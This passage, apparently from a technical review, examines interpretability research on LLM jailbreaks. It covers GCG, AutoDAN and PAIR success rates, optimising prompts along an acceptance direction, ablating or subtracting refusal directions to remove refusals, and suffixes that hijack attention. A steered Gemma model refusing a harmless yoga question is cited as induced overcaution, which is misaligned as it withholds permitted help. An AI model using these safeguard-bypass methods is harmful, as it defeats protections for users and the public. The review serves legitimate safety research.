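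Gao and colleagues also built a defence that pulls outlying values in a vector back towards the average at a few chosen layers. As expected, it brought every jailbreak prompt inside the ball. It raised Vicuna's refusal rate from 5% to 98% against GCG suffixes optimised for individual requests, but only from 2.5% to 21% against AutoDAN. Vicuna still did not refuse most AutoDAN prompts, although they were inside the supposed boundary, so being inside the ball is not enough to make the model refuse.

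A closed harmful region could explain the odd Vicuna results in the distance table. Successful GCG prompts on Vicuna moved away from the harmless centre, but they may have left the harmful region on another side. The projection onto the acceptance direction doesn't measure such sideways movement.

### The same attack under different system prompts

Successful and failed prompts usually differ in wording and length, which makes them hard to compare. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by keeping the attack fixed and changing only the system prompt. They use the term "operational state" for the condition that earlier context puts the model in. Their main experiment tested seven open models in a default state and with five personas based on the Big Five personality traits, using three attacks and 50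 AdvBench requests.

The personas were unrelated to safety, and without an attack the success rate was 0% in every state. With an attack, the differences between states were sometimes large. On Llama-2-7B, the LAA attack succeeded 2% of the time in the default state and 58% of the time when the system prompt described a conscientious person. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 54% to 2% with an agreeable persona. No persona was safer in every case, and the conscientious one made no difference to AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-2-7B.

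Park and colleagues then looked for a matching difference in the representations. In Llama-2-13B under the LAA attack, they recorded the last input token's vector for 50 requests in each of the six states (300 examples). They trained a probe to separate successes from failures and used its direction as the axis. On held-out examples, the probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.976, meaning a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 98% of the time. The average projection for each state also rose with its success rate, with a correlation of 0.94.

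That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only about half a dozen states and the axis was fitted to the outcomes themselves. If a probe predicts which individual attacks will succeed, states with more successes will almost automatically have higher average projections. The same 50 requests also appear in every state, so unless all copies of a request were kept in the same fold during testing, the probe could have learned which requests tend to succeed.

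A harder test uses different system prompts, and for this Park and colleagues applied the axis to 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as "Philosophy Tutor" and "Performance Engineer". On Llama-2-13B these produced success rates from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% in the default state. The AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation between projection and success rate fell to 0.61. The axis captures something that carries over to new prompts, but the drop suggests that it also picks up features of the original personas, a possibility that Park and colleagues acknowledge.

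The probe scored 0.971 at layer 4, almost the same as in the middle and late layers. But *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which studied a different model, found almost no harm signal at the last token before about layer 8. The layer 4 probe may therefore be detecting something simpler about the prompt than whether the model will refuse. Park and colleagues call their axis refusal-related but say they have not established that it plays a causal role.

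Their results show that the text around a fixed attack can change its success rate by more than 50 percentage points, so a prompt's position and its chance of success depend on the whole context. Each percentage in the distance table therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

### Multiple-choice questions

Refusal can also weaken without any attempt at a jailbreak. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two versions of each question in WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One version was the original, and the other was open-ended, with the answer options removed.

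Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended questions and Qwen about 1%. When the prompt included answer options and an instruction to reply with a letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form. Llama was about as accurate on those questions as on the rest, so its answers drew on relevant knowledge.

Epifantsev and colleagues computed a refusal direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts, then measured its cosine similarity with the model's representation of each question. A lower value means the representation is closer to the harmless side. At layer 11 of Llama, questions that the model usually refused had values of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts and about 0.34 for a harmful reference set. The pattern on Qwen was much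 weaker and came from small samples.

These figures are also evidence against a fixed threshold. The open-ended questions that Llama usually refused were only about a quarter of the way from the harmless value to the harmful one, so their position alone would suggest they were mostly harmless.

The instruction to reply with a letter, rather than the answer options, made Llama less likely to refuse multiple-choice questions. Epifantsev and colleagues varied the instructions on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They estimated refusal by the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. With the options but no instruction to reply with a letter, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction to either the system prompt or the user's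 message cut it to about 0.05.

Part of this drop is expected, because a model that follows an instruction to output one letter has little room to refuse. The lower cosine similarity at layer 11 suggests that the instruction also affects earlier processing. But the two formats differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether the shift in the representation causes the loss of refusal or only accompanies it.

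Epifantsev and colleagues therefore identified the attention heads (the separate units within each attention step) that contributed most to the answer letters, and switched off the top ten in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. Some of the rise in "I" may have occurred only because probabilities must add up to 1 and the letters had lost some of theirs. On Qwen, the intervention did not restore refusal.

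The removed heads were in about layers 24 to 31, well after layer 11, so removing them can't have changed the representation at layer 11. A small amount of refusal therefore returned while the question's representation at layer 11 was still as close to the harmless prompts as before.

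## Optimising prompts along the direction as a test of the hypothesis

Lin and colleagues also tested whether moving a prompt along the acceptance direction causes compliance, which the distances between successful and failed prompts can't show. They changed the objective of two existing attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, which normally search for text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a fixed agreeing phrase. The new versions search for text that increases the displacement score s(x), which measures how far the reworded request has moved from the original towards the harmless centre. If this movement helps to cause compliance, prompts chosen for moving farther should succeed more often.

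### Success rates on 520 requests

The experiment used all 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the success rate under the usual objective before the arrow and under the new objective after it.

| Model | No attack | GCG (suffix search) | AutoDAN (genetic rewriting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.19% | 40.96% → 69.42% | 13.08% → 15.00% |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.19% | 26.15% → 62.31% | 5.19% → 4.81% |
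| Llama-3-8B | 1.35% | 57.12% → 73.85% | 1.92% → 8.65% |
| Gemma-7b | 4.81% | 62.31% → 80.77% | 59.81% → 46.15% |
| Vicuna-7b | 3.85% | 99.62% → 98.85% | 99.42% → 99.42% |

Suffix search improved on four of the five models, by 17 to 36 percentage points. With 520 requests, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that AdvBench is repetitive, which makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger. But even if the 520 requests were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the standard error would be less than 7 points, and the gains on the two Llama-2 models would still be at least four times that. More searching doesn't explain the gains either, since the suffix search had a smaller budget under the new objective than under the old one.

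Vicuna had no room to improve, with 518 successes under the old objective and 514 under the new one. It is the model on which ordinary successful suffixes moved prompts away from the harmless centre, so a clear rise or fall in its successes would have been a stronger test of the hypothesis than another gain on Llama.

Lin and colleagues attribute Gemma-7b's exceptions in the distance measurements to poor separation of the anchors, which is hard to reconcile with the 18-point gain on that model. If they are right, the acceptance direction on Gemma would have little to do with harmfulness, and the gain from following it would need another explanation. If the direction does carry information about harmfulness, which is plausible because the variance figure proves little, the gain supports the hypothesis but their explanation for the exceptions is weaker.

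### Why genetic rewriting gained less

The AutoDAN results are mixed. The changes on the two Llama-2 models could be due to chance. On Llama-3-8B, successes rose from 10 to 45, but the new objective had a larger search budget, which may explain some of the rise. On Gemma-7b, successes fell from 311 to 240 despite the larger budget.

Lin and colleagues attribute AutoDAN's success mostly to random variation and say it does not reliably improve whatever objective it is given. In the sample runs they plotted, the objective improved smoothly under suffix search but fluctuated under AutoDAN's genetic rewriting. If they are right, changing AutoDAN's objective should make little difference because the search hardly follows it.

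The distances on Llama-2-7b fit this explanation. Averaged over successes and failures, suffix prompts moved 32% of the way to the harmless centre under the old objective and about 70% under the new one, and their success rate rose by 28 points. AutoDAN prompts moved 21% of the way under the old objective and about 29% under the new one, and their success rate rose by 2 points. A causal effect of movement would produce this pattern, but the comparison covers only two methods on one model.

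Volatility explains the Gemma result less well. A search that isn't guided by its objective should do about equally well with the old objective or the new one, so volatility can account for the lack of a gain but not for a loss of 71 successes. Perhaps the old objective had helped AutoDAN somewhat on Gemma, or the new one led it to prompts that no longer expressed the original question.

### Prompts that moved far and still failed

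The averages also don't show how many prompts moved a long way without succeeding, as the failed PAIR prompts did. On Llama-2-7b, failed suffix prompts under the new objective were on average 64% of the way to the harmless centre, while successful ones under the old objective were only 50% of the way.

Successful prompts under the new objective were farther still, at 73%, so the order Lin and colleagues predicted holds. But the gap between successes and failures shrank from 30 points to 9. Once a search has pushed nearly every prompt a long way along the direction, position predicts less well which prompts will work, and other differences between them matter more. Moving a prompt along the direction makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

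The strength of this conclusion depends on why the prompts failed, since the failures include off-topic answers as well as refusals. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a request about physically hurting people got a cheerful reply with exercises for improving estimation skills. Nothing in the score keeps the request's meaning fixed, and Lin and colleagues recognised that pushing the objective too far could change it.

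An off-topic answer shows that movement is not sufficient for a successful jailbreak, but it is not evidence against the idea that movement makes the model accept a prompt. A refusal at 64% is evidence against that idea, because the representation moved and the model still refused. Lin and colleagues do not separate refusals from off-topic answers, so the 64% could come from a mixture of refused prompts that moved moderately and off-topic prompts that moved very far.

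Two other studies support the stronger conclusion that refusal can survive such a shift. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how much different types of jailbreak lowered a model's representation of harmfulness at the end of the instruction. Successful jailbreaks lowered it significantly on most models, but the size of the reduction did not clearly match how often each type succeeded. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks may instead make the model so inclined to help that it answers a request it still represents as harmful.

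*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3-8B trained to rely on several refusal directions instead of one. When the researchers suppressed some of them, the rest could still make the model refuse. AutoDAN and PAIR prompts reduced the model's alignment with the first two directions by 53–58%, but with the other three by only 25–45%. In a model like this, a prompt could move a long way along one direction and still be refused. Ordinary chat models did not have this training, so the result does not show how often this happens in them.

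### What paraphrasing removes

Lin and colleagues also had gpt-3.5-turbo paraphrase the first 100 attack prompts for Llama-2-7b before the model read them. Successes fell from 75 to 5 for suffix prompts made with the new objective, and from 40 to 1 for those made with the old one. For the two AutoDAN versions, successes fell from 13 and 11 to 1 each.

Lin and colleagues compared the prompts' representations before and after paraphrasing to find out what had changed. They calculated how much of the variation among the prompts came from the difference between the original and paraphrased versions, both in the plane that contains the acceptance direction and in all the other dimensions. For suffix prompts that stopped working, the share was 54% in the plane and 12% elsewhere. For the few that kept working, it was 1% in the plane and 11% elsewhere. They conclude that paraphrasing preserved most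 of the meaning but changed what the model treats as harmfulness, which they conjecture is only loosely connected to overall meaning.

The contrast between 54% and 1% is good evidence that the plane matters for these prompts, even though only five survived. But suffix prompts that had already failed also shifted a great deal in the plane (48%), so paraphrasing moves prompts in the plane whether or not they worked before. The measure also doesn't distinguish movement along the acceptance direction from movement across it.

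The AutoDAN prompts do not follow the pattern. For those that stopped working, the share was only 4% in the plane and 13% elsewhere. They lost their effect with hardly any consistent shift in the part of the representation that is supposed to explain it. However, the number of prompts is small, and the paraphrases were limited to 100 tokens, so long prompts probably lost much of their text.

It is therefore unclear whether the collapse has much to do with harmfulness. Paraphrasing removes or rewrites the text that the attack added, and an attack tuned to exact wording will usually fail without that wording. Prompts optimised with the old objective collapsed just as completely, although their search did not use the acceptance direction.

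### Transfer to other models

The same 100 prompts, written for Llama-2-7b, mostly failed when Lin and colleagues tried them on four other open models and two from OpenAI. Suffix prompts from the new objective succeeded 15 times out of 100 on Vicuna-7b, 6 times on Llama-3-8B, 4 times on Gemma-7b and once on Llama-2-13b. They succeeded once on GPT-4 and 24 times on GPT-3.5, where prompts from the old objective succeeded 30 times.

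Lin and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in how models represent harmfulness, so a prompt moved along one model's acceptance direction would not necessarily move along another's. This is plausible, but the transfer results are only weak evidence for it, because the old objective transferred badly too. Across the four open models, its suffix prompts succeeded 13 times in 400 attempts, compared with 26 for the new objective. That doubling is about what one would expect given the rise in successes on Llama-2-7b itself, from 40 to 75. Prompts fitted to one model tend to work poorly on others, whatever quantity the search was increasing.

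How specific a jailbreak is to one model probably depends on which models are compared. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They judged two models similar if they tended to place the same harmless prompts near one another. In pairs with very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other. In less similar pairs, how well it predicted success varied widely. This result is a correlation and concerns representations in general, but it suggests that some models may share much of what makes a jailbreak work.

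A more direct test of Lin and colleagues' conjecture would measure how far the transferred prompts move along the new model's own acceptance direction. If the conjecture is right, the prompts that fail on that model should have moved little.

### Other explanations for the gain

The large gains under suffix search show that the new objective is better than the old one, but the old one has known weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues argue that a fixed agreeing opening is a poor stand-in for a successful attack. A model that naturally words its agreement differently will seem more robust than it is, and a model can produce the opening and then refuse. In their tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, a slight misalignment between the target text and the model's tokens cut GCG's success rate by 28%. An objective with no target text avoids these problems, so it could do better even if the acceptance direction had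 no special role.

The test is also open to doubt because the score uses the last layer's vector. Raising the score may only make the usual openings of helpful answers more likely and those of refusals less likely. The new objective would then be a looser version of the old one, rewarding many agreeing openings instead of a single sentence. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from layers close to the output because such directions might only block particular refusal words.

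Changing how a reply opens does not always change the rest of it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that a late-layer push made every Qwen3-1.7B reply to an unanswerable question open like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies went on to refuse. Forcing the opening words had the same effect. Lin and colleagues' judge read whole answers, so the successes it counted involved more than a compliant opening, but this doesn't show that the search had changed how the model assessed the request.

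Rewording a prompt also changes many things besides its position along the acceptance direction. In one of Lin and colleagues' successful cases, the model discussed limitations and consequences that the original request had not asked for, apparently because of stray words in the added text. The added text could also affect refusal through features unrelated to the acceptance direction.

A control that used the same search to push prompts equally far along a random direction would help separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues did not run one. They compared their results with the original requests, a well-known roleplay prompt and the two attacks under their usual objectives. If success rose as much in the control, the benefit would come from dropping the fixed opening or from disturbing the representation in general. If it hardly rose, the benefit would come from the acceptance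 direction itself. General disturbance is a plausible cause, since *The Rogue Scalpel* found that adding random directions inside a model could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

The control direction would need to be chosen carefully. A random direction in the two-dimensional plane usually overlaps heavily with the acceptance direction, and only the line perpendicular to it has no overlap. A random direction in the full space has almost no overlap, but prompts vary little along most such directions, so a search might fail simply because it could not move them far enough.

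Later attack research has also rewarded movement along these directions, and some of it comes close to the missing control. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) kept the usual GCG objective on Llama-3.2-1B and added a reward for movement away from the refusal direction. At best, this raised the success rate across 20 requests from 1.4% to 2.1%. Rewarding movement at right angles to the refusal direction helped at least as much, raising the rate from about 1.5% to 2.7%. Too much weight on either reward lowered success below its starting level.

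Those rates are very low, and the sideways result is based on 53 successes compared with 29. Ball and colleagues also tried six weights for each reward, and picking the best of six exaggerates the benefit. The experiment is too small to show that direction doesn't matter, but it shows why a gain from rewarding one direction doesn't prove that the direction is special.

Their larger analysis favours the acceptance-direction account. They made 10,000 ordinary suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests other than those the search had made them for. They took the refusal direction from the layer selected by Arditi and colleagues' method, which avoids the problem with the last layer. Of the suffix properties, the push away from refusal best predicted success on all four models. With the other measurements at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the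 odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and about 37 on Llama-2-7b. Sideways movement had a much smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two.

This analysis is observational, so it can't rule out that effective suffixes do something else that both moves the prompt along the acceptance direction and stops the refusal. Even a well-designed random-direction control wouldn't fully remove this doubt, because every search changes the representation by changing the text. Editing the representation directly, without changing the prompt, avoids this problem.

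## Experiments that add or remove a direction inside the model

A researcher can run a model on the same request twice and edit its internal representation of the request in only one of the runs. If token selection is also made deterministic, any difference between the two answers must come from the edit. The researcher can remove the refusal direction from a harmful request to see whether the model answers, or add it to a harmless request to see whether the model refuses.

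### Switching refusal off and on

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activation between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every post-instruction token. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate vectors. They used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose among the candidates.

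Let r be the chosen vector, r̂ the unit vector that points the same way, and x the model's vector for some token. Addition replaces x with

x′ = x + r

Arditi and colleagues did this at every token, but only at the layer that r came from. It moves a harmless prompt by exactly the distance between the harmless and harmful averages. Ablation replaces x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The part in brackets is the projection of x onto the refusal direction. The researchers ablated this direction at every token and every layer, which stops later layers from adding it back.

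The tests used instructions that were not used to choose the vector. Unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models gave answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca. For example, Gemma 7B IT declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses might strain the body.

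This is good evidence that the models use the direction when they refuse. It is less clear what the direction represents. In the yoga answer, the model invented a danger, possibly because the added vector made the request seem harmful. But a model that has begun to refuse may also make up a reason for refusing.

The result supports the acceptance-direction account only indirectly, because the refusal direction is not the exact opposite of Lin and colleagues' acceptance direction. The two directions come from different layers and different prompts.

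Ablation doesn't necessarily move a harmful prompt towards the harmless ones, either. It sets every prompt's projection to zero, and the harmless prompts may not be near zero. In the earlier two-number example, ablating the acceptance direction would leave the harmful prompts 6.4 units short of the original harmless average, up from 5.

Ablation sets a prompt's component along the refusal direction to zero, which in real models may be closer to the harmless side. In Epifantsev and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, harmless prompts had almost no alignment with this direction, so removing it would put harmful prompts close to the usual harmless value. But this varies by model and layer, so ablation mainly tests whether refusal depends on the direction. Adding or subtracting the difference in means more closely imitates moving a prompt from one cluster to the other.

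### Strengthening a safety pattern against working jailbreaks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, used a similar method and also tested it on prompts that had already succeeded as jailbreaks. They wrote 90 pairs of questions that differ by only one or a few words, such as one about poisoning a dog and one about pampering it. For each model, they kept the pairs in which the model refused the harmful question and answered the harmless one. At every layer, they then subtracted the harmless question's last-token representation from that of the harmful question.

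Li and colleagues kept only the numbers in the average difference vector whose differences were most consistent across pairs. Suppose that across three pairs, the differences in one number are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and those in another are 5, −3 and 4. Both average 2, but the first set is much more consistent, so they would keep the first average and set the second to zero. They call the resulting vector for each layer a safety pattern.

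Subtracting the patterns from eight models raised the share of 520 AdvBench requests they answered from between 0.4% and 48%, depending on the model, to between 91% and 99%, according to GPT-4 with a manual check. Scores on three multiple-choice tests of general ability changed by about half a percentage point at most, so the loss of refusal was not a side effect of broad damage to the models.

The judge mainly checked whether the model answered rather than refused, so some of the responses counted as successes may have been harmless. In one published example of a successful attack, the edited model answered a question about filming pornography with advice on nature documentaries. But a separate classifier, LlamaGuard, flagged 89% to 95% of the answers as unsafe, so harmless answers can't explain most of the increase.

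For the opposite test, Li and colleagues collected 150 jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama-2-7b-chat, 50 each from GCG, PAIR and ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and hides it inside another task. After the researchers added the safety patterns, 8 GCG prompts, 5 PAIR prompts and 9 ReNeLLM prompts still worked. The other 85% stopped working, although their text had not changed.

This experiment addresses how jailbreaks work more directly than an experiment on plain requests. However, the tests of general ability covered only the models with weakened patterns, so they can't show whether a model with strengthened patterns still answers harmless questions. This matters because a model that refused everything would also have stopped all 150 jailbreaks. The experiment also has no control with a random vector of the same size.

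Li and colleagues also plotted the jailbreak prompts before and after the edit and found that the edit moved them from the harmless side towards the harmful side. This adds little evidence, because the patterns are differences between harmful and harmless prompts, so adding one will move a prompt towards the harmful side whether or not the jailbreak had moved it towards the harmless side.

The effect of the edit depended heavily on which layers were changed. On Llama-2-7b-chat, weakening the patterns in the first 16 layers left success at about 1%, but weakening them in the last 16 raised it to 97%. Weakening them in only the last eight layers raised it to 64%, compared with 14% for the eight before those. Some of the effect may therefore come from blocking the words of a refusal just before the model produces them. Arditi and colleagues avoided the late layers because of this possibility.

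### Subtracting the change that a jailbreak makes

The vectors in these experiments come from plain harmful and harmless requests. The researchers behind *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which appeared in 2024 and in its published form in March 2026, started from the jailbreaks instead. They used 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four models. For each type, they compared the representation of a request on its own with that of the same request inside the jailbreak, and averaged the change over n requests:

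v = (1/n) Σ [h(jailbroken request) − h(plain request)]

The result of this subtraction is a jailbreak vector. The same requests appear on both sides, so their topics mostly cancel out, leaving whatever the jailbreak tends to change.

Jailbreak vectors from types that look nothing alike mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. This is far more than chance would produce, but the vectors still differ substantially, since only 16% to 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

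Part of the overlap may also come simply from adding text to the request, which has nothing to do with safety.

The next experiment subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model processed prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks. Subtracting a vector derived from a single jailbreak type lowered the average success rate to about 14% or less, including on jailbreaks of other types. With a random vector, it was 57% to 71%.

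All the prompts had worked before, so their success rate started at 100%. Subtracting a random vector lowered it by 29 to 43 percentage points, which suggests that jailbreaks are fragile. Subtracting a jailbreak vector lowered it by at least 43 points more than a random one did. The part of the change that different jailbreaks share is therefore important to their success, or at least reversing it makes them less likely to succeed.

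Li and colleagues' safety patterns stopped 85% of jailbreaks, about twice the largest effect of a random vector in this comparison. Disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the models and the sizes of the edits differ.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector could lower the jailbreak success rate by undoing the jailbreak or by making the model refuse more in general, and the rate alone doesn't show which. If the vector points partly away from refusal, subtracting it pushes every prompt towards refusal. That would also explain why a vector from one type of jailbreak works against another type. This transfer is consistent with both a mechanism shared by many jailbreaks and a general push towards refusal that defeats jailbreaks with different mechanisms.

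*Understanding Jailbreak Success* proposes that the shared mechanism may be suppression of the model's representation of harmfulness. Most types of jailbreak weakened this representation, but the size of the drop did not correspond to how successful the jailbreak was. The paper describes this evidence as correlational because it comes from measuring the representations rather than editing them.

The mismatch is a problem for a simple version of the idea, in which every further drop in harmfulness makes compliance more likely. It is less of a problem if each model has a threshold of harmfulness below which it usually complies. Further drops below the threshold would make no difference, so two jailbreaks could succeed equally often with very different drops. But the projections of failed PAIR prompts on Lin and colleagues' axis suggest that no single threshold of this kind exists.

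### How a suffix weakens the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues also examined what happens inside the model when an optimised suffix succeeds. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controls for the effect of adding text, a control that the comparison of successful and failed prompts lacked.

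At the last token, the harmful instructions were strongly aligned with the refusal direction, and they stayed strongly aligned with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions, so the drop came from the suffix's content rather than its length.

To find the source of the drop, Arditi and colleagues measured how much each attention head added to the refusal direction at the last token. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions without the adversarial suffix. Adding the suffix shifted most of these heads' attention from the instruction to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

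The steps fit together well because a head can pass on information only from the tokens it attends to. A suffix that attracts its attention could therefore keep the harmful part of the request from reaching the last token, which would weaken the refusal signal. But the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. They also relied on measurement and did not force the heads to attend to the instruction again to check whether the model refused.

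In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions, producing nearly 900,000 prompts. To test which route the attacks depend on, they sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks from these prompts and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different later parts of the text. Blocking the flow to the post-instruction tokens made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking other routes only occasionally had an effect.

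To test whether a suffix only makes the model start its answer with an agreeing phrase, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the phrase themselves. Blocking the flow to the post-instruction tokens still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes, so those suffixes did more than produce the opening words.

The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks, with the same instruction in both. In the failed run, it replaced what the attention steps had added at the post-instruction tokens with the values from the successful run. This alone produced a jailbreak in most cases, without any change to the failed prompt. The post-instruction tokens therefore hold most of what the suffix needs to change, which supports the common choice to measure directions there.

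Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how strongly a suffix dominates what these tokens take in. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the last token as other kinds of added text did, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the instruction's contribution shrank. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to dominate more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. The trend remained among prompts that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of the model complying. Many other measurements at the last token are open to that doubt.

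These experiments give stronger evidence for the route by which the suffix acts than for the direction it acts along, because the patching moved everything that attention had added at those tokens, not just the part along the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix strengthens and how those relate to the directions in earlier work. A more specific test would patch only the part along the refusal direction and compare the result with patching everything else.

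### Why control doesn't establish mechanism

Ablation shows that a model needs the refusal direction to refuse, but not that jailbreaks work by weakening that direction. A jailbreak could weaken it, leave it intact but stop later layers from acting on it, or strengthen a competing tendency, such as following instructions, until that outweighs the refusal. In all three cases, ablating the direction from a plain harmful request would stop the model from refusing, and adding enough of it to a jailbroken request would probably make the model refuse again.

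The amount added affects what the experiment can show. Suppose a plain request has a projection of 10 on the refusal direction and a jailbreak lowers it to 8. If the model refuses again when a researcher restores the projection to 10, the drop was probably what made the jailbreak work. If the model refuses only when the projection reaches 15, the jailbreak must have done something else as well, which the larger addition overcame without reversing. Li and colleagues added the same patterns to all their jailbreaks, whatever each one had changed, so their experiment can't distinguish these cases. Subtracting a jailbreak vector is closer to undoing the attack when the vector comes from the same type of jailbreak, but it reverses every average change, not just the change in refusal.

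*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) connects control and mechanism more closely. It uses transcoders, which approximate each MLP's output as a sum of many small features, to study five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. On any given prompt, about 99% of the features are inactive. Some are irrelevant to the prompt, but others would be active if different features were not inhibiting them. Swain and Dutta call the second kind suppressed features and suspect that jailbreaks create them.

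To find features that refusal depends on, researchers selected 50 candidates per model and set each one to zero on harmful prompts that the model had refused. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance when zeroed. Zeroing the most effective feature did this for 82.5% of refusals. The researchers then used PAIR to rewrite refused prompts into working jailbreaks that made the same request. On the features that scored highest for being both important and suppressed, suppression rose two- to fourfold and activation fell by up to 80%.

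The fall in activation alone would be weak evidence that suppressing these features causes compliance. Swain and Dutta chose the candidate safety features partly because they were more active on refused prompts than on benign ones, and such features may be less active whenever a model complies. But Swain and Dutta also strengthened the suppressing features on refused prompts without changing the text. The safety features became less active and the models complied more often, while strengthening random features had no such effect. This shows that the kind of suppression they observed in jailbreaks can itself cause compliance.

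None of these three experiments restores the features that a jailbreak suppresses. If suppression explains why a particular jailbreak works, returning those features to their original level should make the model refuse, even with the jailbreak's other changes left in place.

Kumar and Ahuja make repairs of this sort, one jailbreak at a time. Their method copies values from the plain request, which the model refuses, into the run on the jailbroken version. Each edit restores one feature at one token to its value in the plain request, so it can't overpower the jailbreak by adding an arbitrary amount. The method makes the edit it estimates will bring the prediction for the first word closest to the original refusal, then recalculates before choosing the next.

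The prompts came from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight edits in the early layers restored the first word of the refusal. On Gemma-3-27B, it took about nine edits, in layer 36 or later. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 edits. The small number of edits needed gives some hope of explaining jailbreaks through a few internal changes, but the measure is generous because restoring the first word was enough to count as success.

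The explanation of one AutoDAN prompt on Llama involves more than one direction. Two edits at layer 11 restored the refusal. One edit, at a post-instruction token, strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark in the user's message, weakened a feature that responds to harmless coding questions. The jailbreak seems to have both hidden the harm and made the request look like ordinary technical work. These two effects could easily appear as a single movement towards the harmless side on a plot of the acceptance direction.

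This kind of explanation still depends on interpreting the features correctly. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis at layer 3, the model started refusing only after the last of five edits, which strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. They think they probably misread the feature. A different short list of edits might also restore the refusal.

Results for PAIR can depend heavily on what researchers measure. The successful PAIR prompts in *HARC* still activated the refusal direction, so they can't have worked simply by weakening it. An attack that hides requests in code, however, lowered both harmfulness and refusal. Swain and Dutta found that PAIR greatly weakened individual features that refusal depends on. Both PAIR results could be right, since a broad direction can stay active while some of the features behind it are suppressed, and the studies used different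 models. Measuring the direction and the features in the same successful PAIR prompts, then separately restoring each to its original level, would show which one the jailbreak had relied on.

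## Experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal

Models usually refuse the harmful anchors and answer the harmless ones, so a move towards the harmless side doesn't show whether a jailbreak changed the model's assessment of harm or only its tendency to refuse. To tell the two apart, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

### What each token position represents

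Zhao and colleagues observed that a model may stop refusing a request when the chat template's post-instruction tokens are left out. The request itself is unchanged, so part of the refusal seems to form at those tokens. They therefore compared the representations at the last token of the request with those at the last post-instruction token.

At each token position, the researchers formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then took the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless requests that it refused, and checked which cluster each was closer to.

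| Exceptions | At the last token of the request | At the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answers | Closer to the refused harmful requests | Closer to the answered harmless requests |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | Closer to the answered harmless requests | Closer to the refused harmful requests |

The clusters follow harmfulness at the end of the request and follow the model's behaviour just before the answer. The first result is more informative. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words, and if the vectors at the end of the request reflected only vocabulary, those requests would probably cluster with the harmful ones. The second result is less surprising, since the model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at that position.

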